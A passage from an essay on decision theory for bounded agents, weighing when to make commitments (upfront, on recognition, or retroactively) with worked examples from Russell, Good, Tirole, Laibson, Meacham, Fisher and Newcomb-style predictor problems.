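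Their alternative begins with a small set of states, the *envelope*, that the agent is likely to pass through on the way to its goal. The program works out the best policy for those states, then keeps adding states and recalculating for as long as it has time. Outside the envelope, the agent falls back on simple reflexes. One version does all the planning before the agent sets off, while another continues planning as the agent moves and takes account of where it has ended up. In tests on robot navigation, planning time grew slowly with the size of the domain.

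For the robot, this is a good compromise between the two proverbs. Leaving out a corridor that it will almost certainly never enter has almost no effect on how well it does. An agent facing predictors can't leave out unlikely situations as safely. In the example by Bošanský and colleagues, the leader's threat applies to a situation that has no chance of arising once she has made the threat, so a planner that kept only likely situations would drop the threat.

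### Putting a price on thought

Several writers have tried to include the time and effort that thinking takes in the theory of rational choice. In the 1950s the economist Herbert Simon argued that people stop searching when they find an option that is good enough, rather than looking for the best one. He called this *satisficing*. Their standard can rise if good options are easy to find and fall if they aren't. A satisficing hitchhiker would accept the first policy she thought of that got her out of the desert.

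The statistician I. J. Good kept the idea of maximising expected utility but allowed for the time and effort that thinking takes. He called this *type II rationality*, to distinguish it from *type I rationality*, in which an agent maximises as if thinking took neither. An agent with type II rationality may be right to act on a crude estimate.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a method for computer programs in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). They treated each computation as an action with a value of its own:

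value of a computation = expected value of the action chosen after it − value of the action that looks best now − cost of the computation

Suppose an agent's favourite action is worth 10 and an alternative seems to be worth 8 on average. A calculation would show whether the alternative is really worth 14 or 2, which are equally likely. She would switch if it were 14 and keep her favourite if it were 2, so with the calculation she can expect 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 12, rather than 10. The calculation is worth doing if the time and effort it takes are worth less than 2. If it could only show that the alternative was worth 9 or 7, it would be worth nothing, because she would keep her favourite in either case.

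The same reasoning applies to working out a commitment before it is needed, with the benefit weighted by how likely the agent is to need it. This weighting makes the 10^616 policies more manageable, since most of them differ only in situations that are very unlikely or where little is at stake. But the agent must have some idea of which situations matter before she has studied them.

The whole approach also faces a well-known objection. Estimating the value of a calculation takes thought, so the agent should presumably first ask whether the estimate is worth making. That question takes thought too, and so on without end, so an agent who had to justify all her thinking in advance would never begin.

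In practice, a program can decide when to stop using a rule that takes little computation. Russell and Wefald's programs looked only one computation ahead. Dean and colleagues gathered statistics beforehand on how much the result tends to improve with further planning, and used them to divide the available time. These rules stop the regress, but they don't explain what makes one stopping point more rational than another.

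Russell and Devika Subramanian offered an explanation in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They asked which *program* is best, given the machine that has to run it. Roughly, if *M* is the machine and *E* the class of environments the agent might face, an agent has *bounded optimality* if it runs the program

*l*\* = argmax over programs *l* that *M* can run of V(*l*, *M*, *E*)

where V is the expected utility of running *l* on *M* in *E*. Thinking costs a program time, and anything it loses by acting late lowers its score. A program that spends too long deciding how long to think will therefore lose to one that gets on with it. The best program may use a crude stopping rule or none at all, and it doesn't have to establish that it is the best. There is no regress in the definition, because the definition never asks the agent to justify its own deliberation.

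This seems to be the right answer to the objection in principle, but it is less helpful to anyone who has to build an agent. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, observe that Russell and his colleagues move the decision problem from the agent to its designer, and that boundedly optimal agents are generally hard to design. The designer has to search through programs instead of policies, and needs a prior over environments to score those programs.

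Bounded optimality can also be used to compare commitment times. Agents that commit at the start, on recognition or retroactively run different programs, and each program has a score for a given machine and class of environments. The score includes the effects of any predictors in those environments that respond to the program. The definition does not favour early commitment, since a program that fills in table entries only as it needs them may outscore one that runs out of time while completing the table.

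### Not knowing what one's own beliefs imply

So far the agent could evaluate any policy she considered, but there were too many to consider them all. Logical uncertainty adds a separate problem, because she may be unable to evaluate even one. The policy formula requires the probability of each outcome, which may depend on mathematics she hasn't done and perhaps can't do.

Oesterheld and colleagues give an example in which an agent chooses between two options. One is worth 0.6 for certain. The other is worth the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Under standard Bayesian theory, the agent should work out the digit and choose accordingly, but nobody is likely to manage the calculation. If the agent can't predict such digits better than chance, it seems rational to take the 0.6. The theory can't represent the ignorance that makes this choice sensible because, as *Embedded Agency*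 (2019) notes, a probability distribution gives probability 1 to anything that is logically true. If the digit is 1, the agent's prior already gives that fact probability 1, even though the agent can't work it out.

More computing power wouldn't always help. In another of their examples, an agent can take a sure payment of 1/2 or an option that pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the sure payment here, and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the agent chooses deterministically and knows every logical truth, including what it will choose. If it is going to take the sure payment, the other option is worth 1, which is better. If it is going to take the other option, that option is worth 0, and the sure payment is better. Either way, it has a reason to choose differently, so no such agent can exist.

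Oesterheld and colleagues respond with a theory of agents that learn over a long series of decisions. In each round, the agent picks an option and estimates the reward it will get. It also considers a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and states the reward to expect from it, called its promise. The set might contain, for instance, everything that a computer can work out within a certain time. The agent is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* if it meets two conditions:

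- On average, in the long run, its estimates don't exceed the rewards it actually gets.
- If a hypothesis goes on promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent keeps testing it by following its recommendations, and the rewards in those tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

The agent may ignore an attractive offer only if it has repeatedly tried offers from the same source and lost by doing so.

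Suppose that in each round *t* the agent can either bet on the 2^*t*-th binary digit of pi or take a sure payment of *x*, which varies by round. One hypothesis always recommends the sure payment and promises *x*. Its promise is always correct, so the agent can't keep estimating less than *x*. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than 1/2. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of the bet will pay 1/2 on average, which is more than promised, so its estimates can't stay much below 1/2 either. Since its estimates mustn't exceed its actual rewards on average, it has to earn at least the larger of 1/2 and *x*. To do that, it must learn to bet when *x* is below 1/2 and take the sure payment when *x* is above 1/2. It then behaves as if each digit were equally likely to be 0 or 1, even though mathematics fixes every digit.

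A bounded agent can do this. Oesterheld and colleagues describe an algorithm that holds an auction among the hypotheses in each round. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays out what it promised and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of funds. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance from time to time, so the agent never stops testing it altogether. The algorithm takes only slightly more time to run than the hypotheses themselves. It draws in part on the logical inductor, an earlier algorithm by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues that assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. Researchers have also tried to use the logical inductor to choose policies.

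These agents learn to one-box in Newcomb's problem, because a hypothesis that recommends one-boxing and predicts the million proves right. They would presumably also learn to refuse to pay Omega. The agent maximises its reward in the present round, and once the coin has come up tails, a hypothesis that recommends keeping the $100 is right every time. So the theory doesn't require the agent to know everything its beliefs imply, but it also doesn't lead the agent to choose by its prior.

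It also doesn't help an agent that has just come into existence. Both conditions concern the long run, so an agent can satisfy them even if it starts with any finite number of bad decisions. Oesterheld and colleagues say that a rational agent must eventually bet at even odds on remote digits of pi, but needn't do so at first. That is reasonable for most decisions, because the agent will get another chance, but it can't use later rounds to improve an irrevocable commitment it made in the first.

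## The case for committing when the value is recognised

An agent who makes commitments only when she sees a use for them has far less to work out, because she thinks only about the situations that actually come up. By then she usually knows more about them, but she may see the use for a commitment too late.

### Thinking early and thinking late

A toy model with invented numbers gives a rough comparison of the saving and the danger. Suppose a situation arises with probability *p*. The right commitment gains the agent *g* if she makes it in time, and examining the situation to find that commitment takes effort worth *c*. If the situation arises and she hasn't examined it beforehand, she notices in time with probability *s*.

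Examining the situation at the start costs *c* for certain and gains *g* only if the situation arises, so it is worth *pg* − *c*. If she waits, she pays for the thinking only when the situation arises and she notices, so waiting is worth *ps*(*g* − *c*). Early examination is therefore better only if

*pg*(1 − *s*) > *c*(1 − *ps*)

The left side is the average gain she would miss by failing to notice, and the right side is the average thinking effort she would save by waiting.

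Now suppose the agent could meet a million such situations, each with *p* = 0.00001, *g* = 100, *c* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.8. She can expect to meet ten of them. If she examines the whole million at the start, she spends 10,000 on thinking to gain 1,000, for a net loss of 9,000. If she waits, she notices about eight of the ten, spends 0.08 on thinking and gains about 800. She misses about two commitments worth 100 each, but to find them in advance she would have had to spend 10,000 examining every situation.

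With these values of *p*, *c* and *s*, only commitments worth more than about 5,000 deserve examination at the start. Between 1,000 and 5,000, examining early would be better than never examining, but waiting would be better still. The hitchhiker's commitment qualifies easily, because being able to promise honestly saves her $979,010 on average. If a unit is a dollar, she should examine the case in advance even with only one chance in 19 million of meeting the driver.

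The threshold depends heavily on *s*. It rises to about 100,000 if the agent would notice 99% of situations in time. If she would never notice in time, waiting is worth nothing and the threshold falls to 1,000. This is the case for someone who first hears of Omega after the coin has landed, because Omega made its prediction before she could commit.

Some of the things the model leaves out favour waiting even more. For example, to pick out the commitments worth more than 5,000, the agent needs a rough estimate of each one's worth. If even a glance at a situation reduced her payoff by 0.001, glancing at all million would reduce it by 1,000, as much as the whole set of commitments could gain her.

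Other omissions favour thinking early. People think less well in a hurry, so an agent might lose more by examining a situation at the last minute, though waiting would still gain about 400 if each late examination lost her 50 instead of 0.01. More seriously, the model counts the thinking for each situation separately, when one resolution can cover many. Suppose the agent could adopt a general rule that covered all million situations, such as keeping to any bargain that got her rescued. If thinking it through lost her less than about 200, she would do better than by waiting. An agent with bounded optimality, whose program does as well as any that its machine can run, might therefore adopt a few broad rules and high-stakes commitments at the start and leave the rest until they come up.

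In *Thinking Ahead*, the economists Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2005) study a similar choice between early and late thinking. An investor must decide when to put money into a project. Once she has invested, one of two cases will arise, and in either she must choose between a safe option with a known return and a risky one whose return she can discover only by thinking. Each attempt at thinking either succeeds or uses up a period of time. Thinking before she invests delays the whole project and may waste effort on a case that never arises, while thinking afterwards leaves her money earning nothing until she decides.

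Her best plan depends on how much the project costs. Suppose the two cases are equally likely, the safe option returns 11, and the risky one returns 20 or 4 with equal probability. Half her attempts at thinking succeed, and she values a return 10% less for each period she waits. By Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's formulas, she should invest at once if the project costs less than about 5.9, and think once she knows which case she is in. If it costs between 5.9 and 9, she should think about one case first, invest immediately if the news is good, and otherwise think about the other case as well. She should plan for both cases before investing only if the project costs more than 9.

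Bolton and Faure-Grimaud recommend starting with the cases that are most likely and easiest to solve. They also find that quick thinkers should leave more of their thinking until it's needed. When there are very many possible cases, the best plan is to act immediately on a guess and think further only when a problem arises. This agrees with the example of a million situations above, even though their investor always notices a problem and loses only time by waiting.

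### Free information and irreversible choices

Every commitment in the toy model is a good one, but in practice an agent can bind herself and then learn something that makes her wish she hadn't. She would therefore have a reason to wait even if thinking took no time or effort.

The standard result here is a theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967. As Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Good proved that, in Savage's decision theory, a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence rather than ignore it. (Frank Ramsey had made a similar argument in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.)

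The proof is short. Suppose the agent can either choose an act A now, or first learn the result *e* of some experiment and then choose. Her expected utility is

choosing now: max over A of Σ P(*e*) × E[U | A, *e*]

choosing after: Σ P(*e*) × max over A of E[U | A, *e*]

If she chooses now, she must take the same act whatever the result. If she chooses afterwards, she can pick the best act for each result. She could still pick the same act every time, so she can't do worse by waiting, and she does strictly better on average if there is any chance that the result will change her mind.

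Suppose a merchant offers the agent a binding contract under which she gains 100 if he is honest and loses 60 if he isn't, and she thinks these are equally likely. Signing now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 60 = 20, which is better than refusing. But if she can find out whether he is honest before she signs, she can expect 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50.

The difference of 30 is the *option value* of leaving the contract unsigned. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed option value in 1974, as did Claude Henry, whom Bolton and Faure-Grimaud cite. An irreversible act can look good on average and still be a mistake today, because it gives up the chance to act on what one learns later. The agent should sign now only if she would lose more than 30 by waiting. If she could cancel the contract for free once she knew more, she would keep this option after signing.

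Commitments are awkward in this respect, because being hard to reverse is often what makes them useful. A hitchhiker who kept the option of not paying once she reached the cash machine would have nothing to offer the driver.

Good's theorem also needs precise probabilities, which a bounded agent may not have. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, at least under the plausible existing theories of how such agents should choose. So an agent who can only place the probability that the merchant is honest between 0.2 and 0.7 can't use the theorem to conclude that investigating him is worthwhile.

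The most important exception is that the theorem and the argument from option value can fail when others respond to what the agent knows or has yet to decide. The two lines in the proof use the same probabilities and utilities. This is reasonable for an agent on her own, since the merchant's honesty doesn't depend on whether she investigates it. When somebody treats her differently because she will look before choosing, the two lines describe different situations, so the comparison no longer holds. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" as a general claim and re-examines the proof's presuppositions.

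By the reasoning above, the hitchhiker should wait until she knows whether she has been rescued before she decides whether to pay, but if she waits, she is likely to be left in the desert. In Chicken, if a driver keeps hold of her steering wheel while she waits for more information, her opponent may throw his away first.

An agent can sometimes wait to commit without harm, even when others respond to its commitments. The hitchhiker can keep learning until the driver looks at her face, and she loses nothing by not having committed years earlier.

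### How much flexibility to give up

The economics paper *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) examines how much a person should restrict her later choices between spending and saving. By the time she chooses, she will know how much she needs to spend, which nobody else can check, but she will also be tempted to spend too much. She should remove all her later choices if she expects temptation and no new information, and keep them all if she expects new information and no temptation.

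When she expects both, she often does best by requiring herself to save a minimum amount and otherwise leaving herself free. Suppose her need, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and temptation makes her give future benefits only 80% of the weight she now thinks they deserve. She will then spend as much as an untempted person with a need of θ/0.8. At θ = 1, she spends as if her need were 1.25, which is a need she could really have. Above θ = 1.2, she spends as if her need were greater than 1.5, which she already knows is impossible, so she loses nothing useful by ruling out that much spending.

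The best minimum is stricter than this. It takes effect whenever θ is above 1, which is half the time, and limits her spending to what would suit a need of 1.25, the average need in those cases. Under such a rule, she commits herself only where her later choice would give her little information about what she really needs.

Amador and colleagues show that a minimum of this kind is the best possible arrangement exactly when the distribution of needs meets a certain mathematical condition, as the even spread in the example does. In their *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, Ambrus and Egorov point out that two of the original paper's other results were wrong. Amador and colleagues had claimed that, with only two possible levels of need, a person never has to "burn money", which means attaching a pure waste of resources to one of her options to make it less tempting. Ambrus and Egorov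 show that burning money can be part of the best arrangement, even in the state of greatest need. A good commitment can therefore be more complicated than a minimum, but temptation is still a reason to restrict later choices, and new information is still a reason to leave them open.

Governments face the same difficulty with their budgets. Halac and Yared study rules for a government that tends to overspend and privately observes how the economy is doing. They note that a fiscal constitution can't spell out a policy for every possible shock, so it may be best to leave the government some discretion.

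Most people aren't eager to buy commitments, even though commitments can help them resist temptation. Laibson reports in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* that usually only a minority of people in experiments choose to restrict their future choices, and they are rarely willing to pay much to do so. Hardly any commitment products have appeared on the market without the help of behavioural economists or their students.

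Laibson explains this with a model of procrastination. A person has a chore that takes an hour. Her hour is worth anything from $0 to $40, with every value equally likely, and she learns each morning what it is worth that day. Every day she puts the chore off costs her $5. She is *present-biased*, meaning she gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, and she counts later costs at only 70% of their value. Before the first day, she can bind herself, at no charge, to do the chore that day.

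If she binds herself, the chore costs her $20 on average. If she stays free, she will do it on the first day when her hour is worth less than about $14.70. She will wait longer than she would now like, but her total cost, including the delays, will average about $16. A person with no bias would do the chore on the first day when her hour was worth less than $20, at an average cost of $15, so procrastination costs her only about a dollar. Binding herself would cost about $4 more than staying free, because she could no longer choose a convenient day.

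A free commitment becomes attractive if each day's delay costs between about $11 and $37. Below that range she would rather choose her own day, and above it she will do the chore immediately anyway. Even within the range, the commitment never saves her more than about $2, so she won't buy it if setting it up takes $5 in money and trouble. People who underestimate their bias want it even less. For example, if she expects to count later costs at 85% of their full value, the range shrinks to roughly $15 to $27.

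Laibson's calculation is good evidence that an agent shouldn't buy every commitment that would cure a temptation. But Laibson defines commitment as a pure restriction on one's choices, with no strategic benefit, so the calculation doesn't apply to the hitchhiker, whose commitment is valuable because the driver responds to it.

### Contracts that leave things out

Contracts involve two parties who respond to each other, yet most contracts still leave a great deal out. Tirole (2008), in *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts*, attributes this to the effort that foresight takes. Anyone could foresee that the price of oil might rise, for example, but the parties may not think of it and so may not link the price they agree to the price of oil. In his model, the parties know that they may have missed something, but not what.

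A buyer and a seller can sign a standard contract, which may turn out to be wrong for the buyer. Before signing, the buyer can spend resources looking for problems. If he misses one, the two renegotiate after delivery. Fixing the problem then costs an extra amount *a*, and the seller takes a share of what the buyer gains from the change. Tirole calls this a *hold-up*, because by then the buyer can't turn to another seller.

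Thinking ahead benefits the buyer and seller jointly only because it avoids *a*, the cost of a late change. If late changes are free, they should do no thinking in advance and simply fix whatever goes wrong, since the hold-up only moves money from one to the other. But the buyer wants to avoid losing that money, so he looks for problems anyway, and the contract becomes more complete than it should be. If *a* is large enough, the contract is less complete than it should be, because the buyer does all the thinking but shares the benefit with the seller, and so thinks too little.

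This helps in judging the toy model, since *a* is another cost of settling things late. When mistakes are easy to fix, even an agent that knows about a possible problem may do well to ignore it until it happens. Tirole also gives a reason to be suspicious of an agent's eagerness to plan. The agent may be thinking ahead only to get a larger share of a fixed amount, which is worthwhile for the agent but wasteful for the group as a whole.

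Tirole's buyer also shows how others can respond to what a person knows without being predictors in Omega's sense. Suppose the right design is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller 60 to make. The standard design has a 0.2 probability of being wrong, which would make it worth 30 less. The buyer and seller have equal bargaining power. If the seller thinks the buyer never checks for mistakes, she expects to profit later from any mistake and will accept 77 for the standard design. If she thinks he would have found half of all mistakes, she considers an unaltered contract less likely to contain one and wants about 78.33. The buyer therefore does best if he checks the contract but the seller thinks he doesn't.

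### Outlines now, details later

The partial plans that Verbeek takes from Bratman settle some things early and leave the rest for later. They also form a hierarchy. Someone who decides to attend a conference has to work out how to get there, and once she decides to fly, she has to choose a flight. Each decision rules out some options, so she no longer considers going to a faculty meeting on the same day as the conference. Bratman calls this a "filter of admissibility". She could still go to the meeting, but that would be irrational while she has the plan.

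This wouldn't save much effort if she reopened every question the next morning. So planners tend not to reconsider a plan unless they get new information. Even then, it can be rational to stick to the plan if there is too little time to think properly. Verbeek's Ulysses foresaw that he would want to join his friends, so he learns nothing new when the desire comes.

Verbeek doesn't think people should make such plans whenever they expect to change their minds. He gives the example of Mark, an eleven-year-old who finds girls revolting and has noticed that slightly older boys do not. Mark expects to change too, but he shouldn't vow to avoid girls for life. He has no reason to think his judgement will be worse at sixteen, and what is good for him may have changed by then. Ulysses has reason to distrust the judgement he will make outside the bar, so he should decide beforehand. If he doubts he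 can keep to that decision, he should take another route home.

An agent should leave a question open if she expects to know more later, and settle it now if she expects only to think less clearly. The hitchhiker fits neither case. At the cash machine she is calm, in no hurry and better informed than she was in the desert. Govert den Hartogh, whose view Verbeek discusses, compares an earlier decision to a doctor's orders, which we follow because the doctor judges our case better than we do. On that account, the hitchhiker has no reason to defer to her earlier self. If she should pay, her earlier decision must bind her for some other reason.

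Verbeek thinks that decisions can do this, despite the objection, called *bootstrapping*, that this seems to create a reason out of nothing. His counterexample is a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and Jane on tails. It lands tails. It would now be unfair to give the treat to Peter, although nothing about either child has changed. John Broome suggested to Verbeek that this is unfair because Peter would have received the treat on heads. Verbeek answers that this is true only because the mother decided it. The example makes it plausible that a decision can bind without any device to enforce it, but the mother has no preference between the children, while the hitchhiker would much rather keep her $1,000.

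Chrisoula Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* takes up that harder case. It presents a puzzle in which commitment can seem either redundant or irrational. An agent who still prefers the option when the time comes doesn't need a commitment to choose it, and if she no longer prefers it, it's hard to see why she should.

Andreou thinks this kind of restraint is sometimes the only way to get the benefits of cooperation or self-control. She describes a person saving for retirement with small amounts from each pay cheque. One contribution makes almost no difference, so the person would rather spend the money and leave the saving to future selves. Someone who reasons like this every time retires with no savings, which is worse by each self's standards than if all of them had saved a little.

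A precommitment device, such as an account she can't withdraw from, could solve the problem. But Andreou points out that suitable devices can be hard to identify or obtain. A procrastinator may sincerely want one but put off setting it up, so it would be unfair to conclude that anyone without a device doesn't care about the goal.

The alternative is *resoluteness*, a willingness to stick to a plan even when it conflicts with one's present preferences. Andreou examines several arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. Some focus on when it is rational not to reconsider. Others evaluate the agent's way of deliberating rather than each act separately, and conclude that she should act in line with a beneficial way of deliberating. If these arguments succeed, paying for a device may be "a needlessly roundabout route" to something the agent could achieve by making up her mind. She would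 need devices only if she were irrationally irresolute. Someone who agrees with Parfit about the drug will reject the arguments based on ways of deliberating.

Resoluteness would make committing on recognition much easier. As the car slows down, a resolute hitchhiker can decide to pay, and the decision is enough because the driver is good at telling whether passengers mean what they say. She doesn't need a contract, a witness or a drug, none of which she is likely to find in a desert. Resoluteness would help her less in Chicken, where an opponent who can't see her resolve has no reason to swerve. It wouldn't help a passenger who slept through the journey and first thought about payment in the city, because she would have no earlier decision to stick to.

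## The case for honouring commitments one never made

The passenger who slept through the journey never decided whether to pay, so being resolute can't help her. She can still ask what she would have decided if she had been awake, and then do it. This is retroactive commitment, and it has four steps:

1. She meets a situation and sees that somebody else's behaviour may have depended on what she would do in it.
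2. She reconstructs an earlier vantage point, meaning what she knew before she learned the facts that now tempt her.
3. She works out which commitment would have had the highest expected utility from there.
4. She does what that commitment would have required.

At the cash machine, paying looks to the sleeper like a loss of $1,000, but she pays because she would have bound herself to do so in the desert. She works this out once, for the one driver she met, whereas an upfront agent would have worked it out at her creation, along with an enormous number of other cases.

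### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

The case for this procedure doesn't depend on predictors. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) starts from Satan's Apple, a puzzle by Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve faster and faster, finishing in two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. If she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in Eden, and that loss is worth −10.

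Taking each piece makes Eve slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, because one piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had bound herself to stop after the hundredth piece, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden.

Arntzenius and his co-authors blame Eve's inability to bind herself, and not the theory of choice she followed. Meacham replies that a problem in which Eve can bind herself is a different problem. Omniscience would help her too, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. The excuse would work if no rule could save an Eve who can't bind herself. Meacham constructs one that does, by telling her to act as she would have bound herself to act. He ranks each complete strategy *s* by

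CoEU(*s*) = Σ P₀(*w* : *s*) × U₀(*w*)

where P₀ and U₀ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities, and P₀(*w* : *s*) is the probability of outcome *w* given the strategy. Causal and evidential theorists calculate that probability differently, so there is a version of the rule for each. The draft calls the rule *committal decision theory*, and the version published in 2010 calls it cohesive.

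Meacham's sum is the same as the policy formula, but he applies it to an agent who may never have thought about policies before. His rule doesn't require her to have planned, foreseen or committed herself to anything. It also lets her use what she has learned, because a strategy can assign different acts to different states of belief.

A bounded agent may not remember her initial probabilities. Meacham offers a variant in which she averages over what they might have been and uses her present utilities. Suppose Omega asks for $100 and she can't recall what probability she once gave to No-mega, who rewards people for refusing Omega. She is 80% confident that it was 0.1 and 20% confident that it was 0.6, which averages to 0.2. On that average, paying was worth $4,950 × 0.8 = $3,960 and refusing was worth $10,000 × 0.2 = $2,000, so she pays.

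In Satan's Apple, a real commitment would also have specified how many pieces Eve eats, which an unmade commitment leaves open. Stopping after the hundredth piece is very good, but stopping one piece later is always slightly better, so no strategy is best. If Eve works out a good strategy again at each piece, she can always find one that lets her take that piece, and she will eat the whole apple. She needs a fixed rule for choosing among good strategies, such as eating the fewest pieces that get her within a millionth of the whole. That rule stops her after the twentieth piece every time she applies it.

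Meacham admits that rules of this kind have awkward results of their own. In one example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Suppose going and staying sober is worth 10 to her, staying at home 6, and going and drinking −20. The best strategy is to go and stay sober, so the rule requires her to go. But if she has an even chance of drinking once there, the expected value of going is −5. The rule assumes she will carry out the whole strategy. An agent who knows that she won't should, like Verbeek's Ulysses, take another route home.

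A more basic worry is that it seems unreasonable for her to act on her initial probabilities when she has better ones now. Meacham answers that if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes, the objection assumes what it has to prove. He thinks a rule is justified by giving intuitively correct answers, and committal decision theory does well in cases such as Eve's. The argument is fair, but it means that any horrifying answer the rule gives counts against the rule.

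### Critical points and the great commitment

Justin Fisher's *Disposition-Based Decision Theory* develops David Gauthier's idea that a rational act is one that comes from a good disposition. Fisher doesn't think intuitions about cases can decide between this theory and CDT. He argues instead that his theory better serves the purposes for which people actually use the notion of rationality.

To find the right disposition, Fisher picks out a *critical point* for each scenario, the latest time before the choice when the agent would naturally have had a chance to shape her dispositions. In Newcomb's problem, it comes before she visits the predictor. The agent asks which disposition it would have been best to have from that point on and acts on it. Different choices can have different critical points, so she needn't always go back to the time of her creation.

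*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* makes the standard objection to theories of this kind, which is that a reward for being disposed to act irrationally doesn't make the act any more reasonable. Parfit's drug example illustrates this objection, which applies equally to Meacham's rule.

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026), Schmied tries to avoid that dispute by conceding the word "rational" to CDT or EDT and presenting the great commitment as loyalty to one's past self. Wei Dai objected in the comments that this gives up too early on finding an account of rationality under which people should simply do what is rational. Schmied suggested that rationality might have two facets, one for choosing acts and one for keeping commitments. In the end, Schmied doesn't accept the reframing either, and recommends it mainly for talking to people who find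 functional decision theory absurd.

Schmied's main complaint about theories like Fisher's is that a person who forms many separate dispositions will have none ready for a situation she didn't anticipate. A defender of Fisher replied in a comment on the essay that she needn't have anticipated it, because she can imagine an ideally rational agent with the information she had at the critical point and ask which disposition that agent would have adopted. On this reading, Fisher's theory and the great commitment are very similar. They differ only in which earlier vantage point the agent uses, and a single critical point at the beginning of time would remove that difference.

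The defender at first thought nobody could adopt such an all-embracing disposition, because there were too many possibilities to consider. Schmied answered that the resolution can stay vague, and that the agent works out whether it applies only when she is in a particular situation.

### What the procedure saves

That answer explains why retroactive commitment appeals to a bounded agent. Of the million situations in the earlier example, she examines only the ten that arise, and she can benefit even from those she notices late, if the other parties predict her correctly. She still has to think about some situations that never arise, because the value of a commitment in one situation can depend on what she would do in others.

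Dai changed his theory in 2010 because of an example of this. Omega tells you that it has just copied you, and that one of you is number 1 and the other number 2. You are number 1. Each of you must choose A or B without talking to the other. You each get $10 if you choose different letters and nothing if you choose the same one.

Suppose number 1 thinks only about her own choice. She knows that number 2 reasons exactly as she does, so she asks what number 2 will do if she picks A. If number 2 would also pick A, then by symmetry number 2 would match a choice of B, and she gets nothing either way. If number 2 would pick B, then by symmetry number 2 would pick A if she picked B, and she gets $10 either way. In both cases, A and B look equally good to her. If she breaks the tie alphabetically, number 2 does too, and they both get nothing. Even each tossing a coin would be better, earning them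 $5 each on average.

She succeeds if she puts her number aside and compares complete rules:

| Letter for number 1 | Letter for number 2 | Each receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two rules tie for best, and she takes the first. She looks up the letter for number 1 only after choosing the rule, and it is A. Number 2 goes through the same table, settles the tie the same way and chooses B. They had no chance to agree on a plan before Omega copied them, but each can reconstruct the plan they would have made.

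This works because they start from the same vantage point and break ties by the same rule, as Eve had to do from one piece to the next. Dai noted that the solution is simple when all the agents share a program and preferences. He took the example as a warning about agents who don't, because reasoning from the correlation between choices had failed even for one person and her copy.

The table also shows the limits of the saving. Number 1 will never be in number 2's position, but she still has to include it in her calculation. With ten copies and ten letters there would be ten billion possible rules, though an agent could think of "take the letter that matches your number" without listing them. If a predictor links thousands of situations in no simple pattern, an agent who meets one of them may have to solve the whole problem that the upfront agent could not solve. Waiting then helps only because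 the agent may never meet any of those situations.

### Predictions made before the change

This section has not yet explained how the agent came to use the retroactive procedure. If she adopts it part-way through her life, some people may already have predicted her behaviour. Whether her new resolution covers those predictions depends on how she reasons when she makes it.

Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite herself at noon. At three o'clock, a predictor with 99% accuracy will examine her and then fill the boxes for Newcomb's problem. If she rewrites herself to take one box, she causes the predictor to expect it, so her expected payoff is $990,000 instead of $11,000.

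Now suppose the predictor examined her at nine that morning. The opaque box is already either full, with probability *q*, or empty. A rewrite that takes one box is worth $1,000,000 × *q*, and one that takes both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is.

The best rewrite by her own standards therefore one-boxes for the predictor that comes at three and two-boxes for the one that came at nine. This distinguishes Son-of-CDT from an updateless agent. Son-of-CDT's choice depends on when the predictor got its information. If the predictor forecasts at three from a brain scan taken at nine, the rewrite can't affect the scan, so Son-of-CDT takes both boxes.

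| Agent | Examined after the change | Examined before the change |
|---|---|---|
| CDT agent who doesn't change | Two boxes, $11,000 | Two boxes, $11,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | One box, $990,000 | Two boxes, $11,000 |
| Agent who changes to full retroactive commitment | One box, $990,000 | One box: $990,000 if the predictor foresaw the change, $10,000 if it expected her to stay a CDT agent |

Most of the disagreement is about the bottom right entry. If the predictor really is 99% accurate about her final choice, it must have foreseen the change, and agents who honour old predictions do much better than Son-of-CDT. If it only extrapolated from her habits at nine o'clock, it will have left the box empty for almost all of these agents, and honouring its prediction just loses them $1,000.

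The agent can't solve the problem by changing sooner. Meacham considers a predictor who forecasts the agent's choice before the agent is born. Even a causal reasoner who could bind herself from her first moment would take both boxes, because nothing she did could affect the forecast. The case is awkward for Fisher too, since an agent has no natural opportunity to shape her dispositions before she exists. He could move the critical point back to the people or processes that produced her, whose dispositions helped cause hers. That gives the right result, but the earlier point is hardly a natural opportunity for her.

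An evidential reasoner, by contrast, excludes from her resolution only cases where she already knows the result. At noon she doesn't know what is in the box, and turning herself into a one-boxer is good evidence that the predictor saw it coming at nine, so she is happy for her resolution to cover the earlier prediction. But if she has seen that the box is empty, or Omega has told her that the coin came up tails, a resolution to leave money behind in that very case is only bad news. One commenter on Schmied's essay concluded that it may matter a great deal whether people make such resolutions causally or evidentially.

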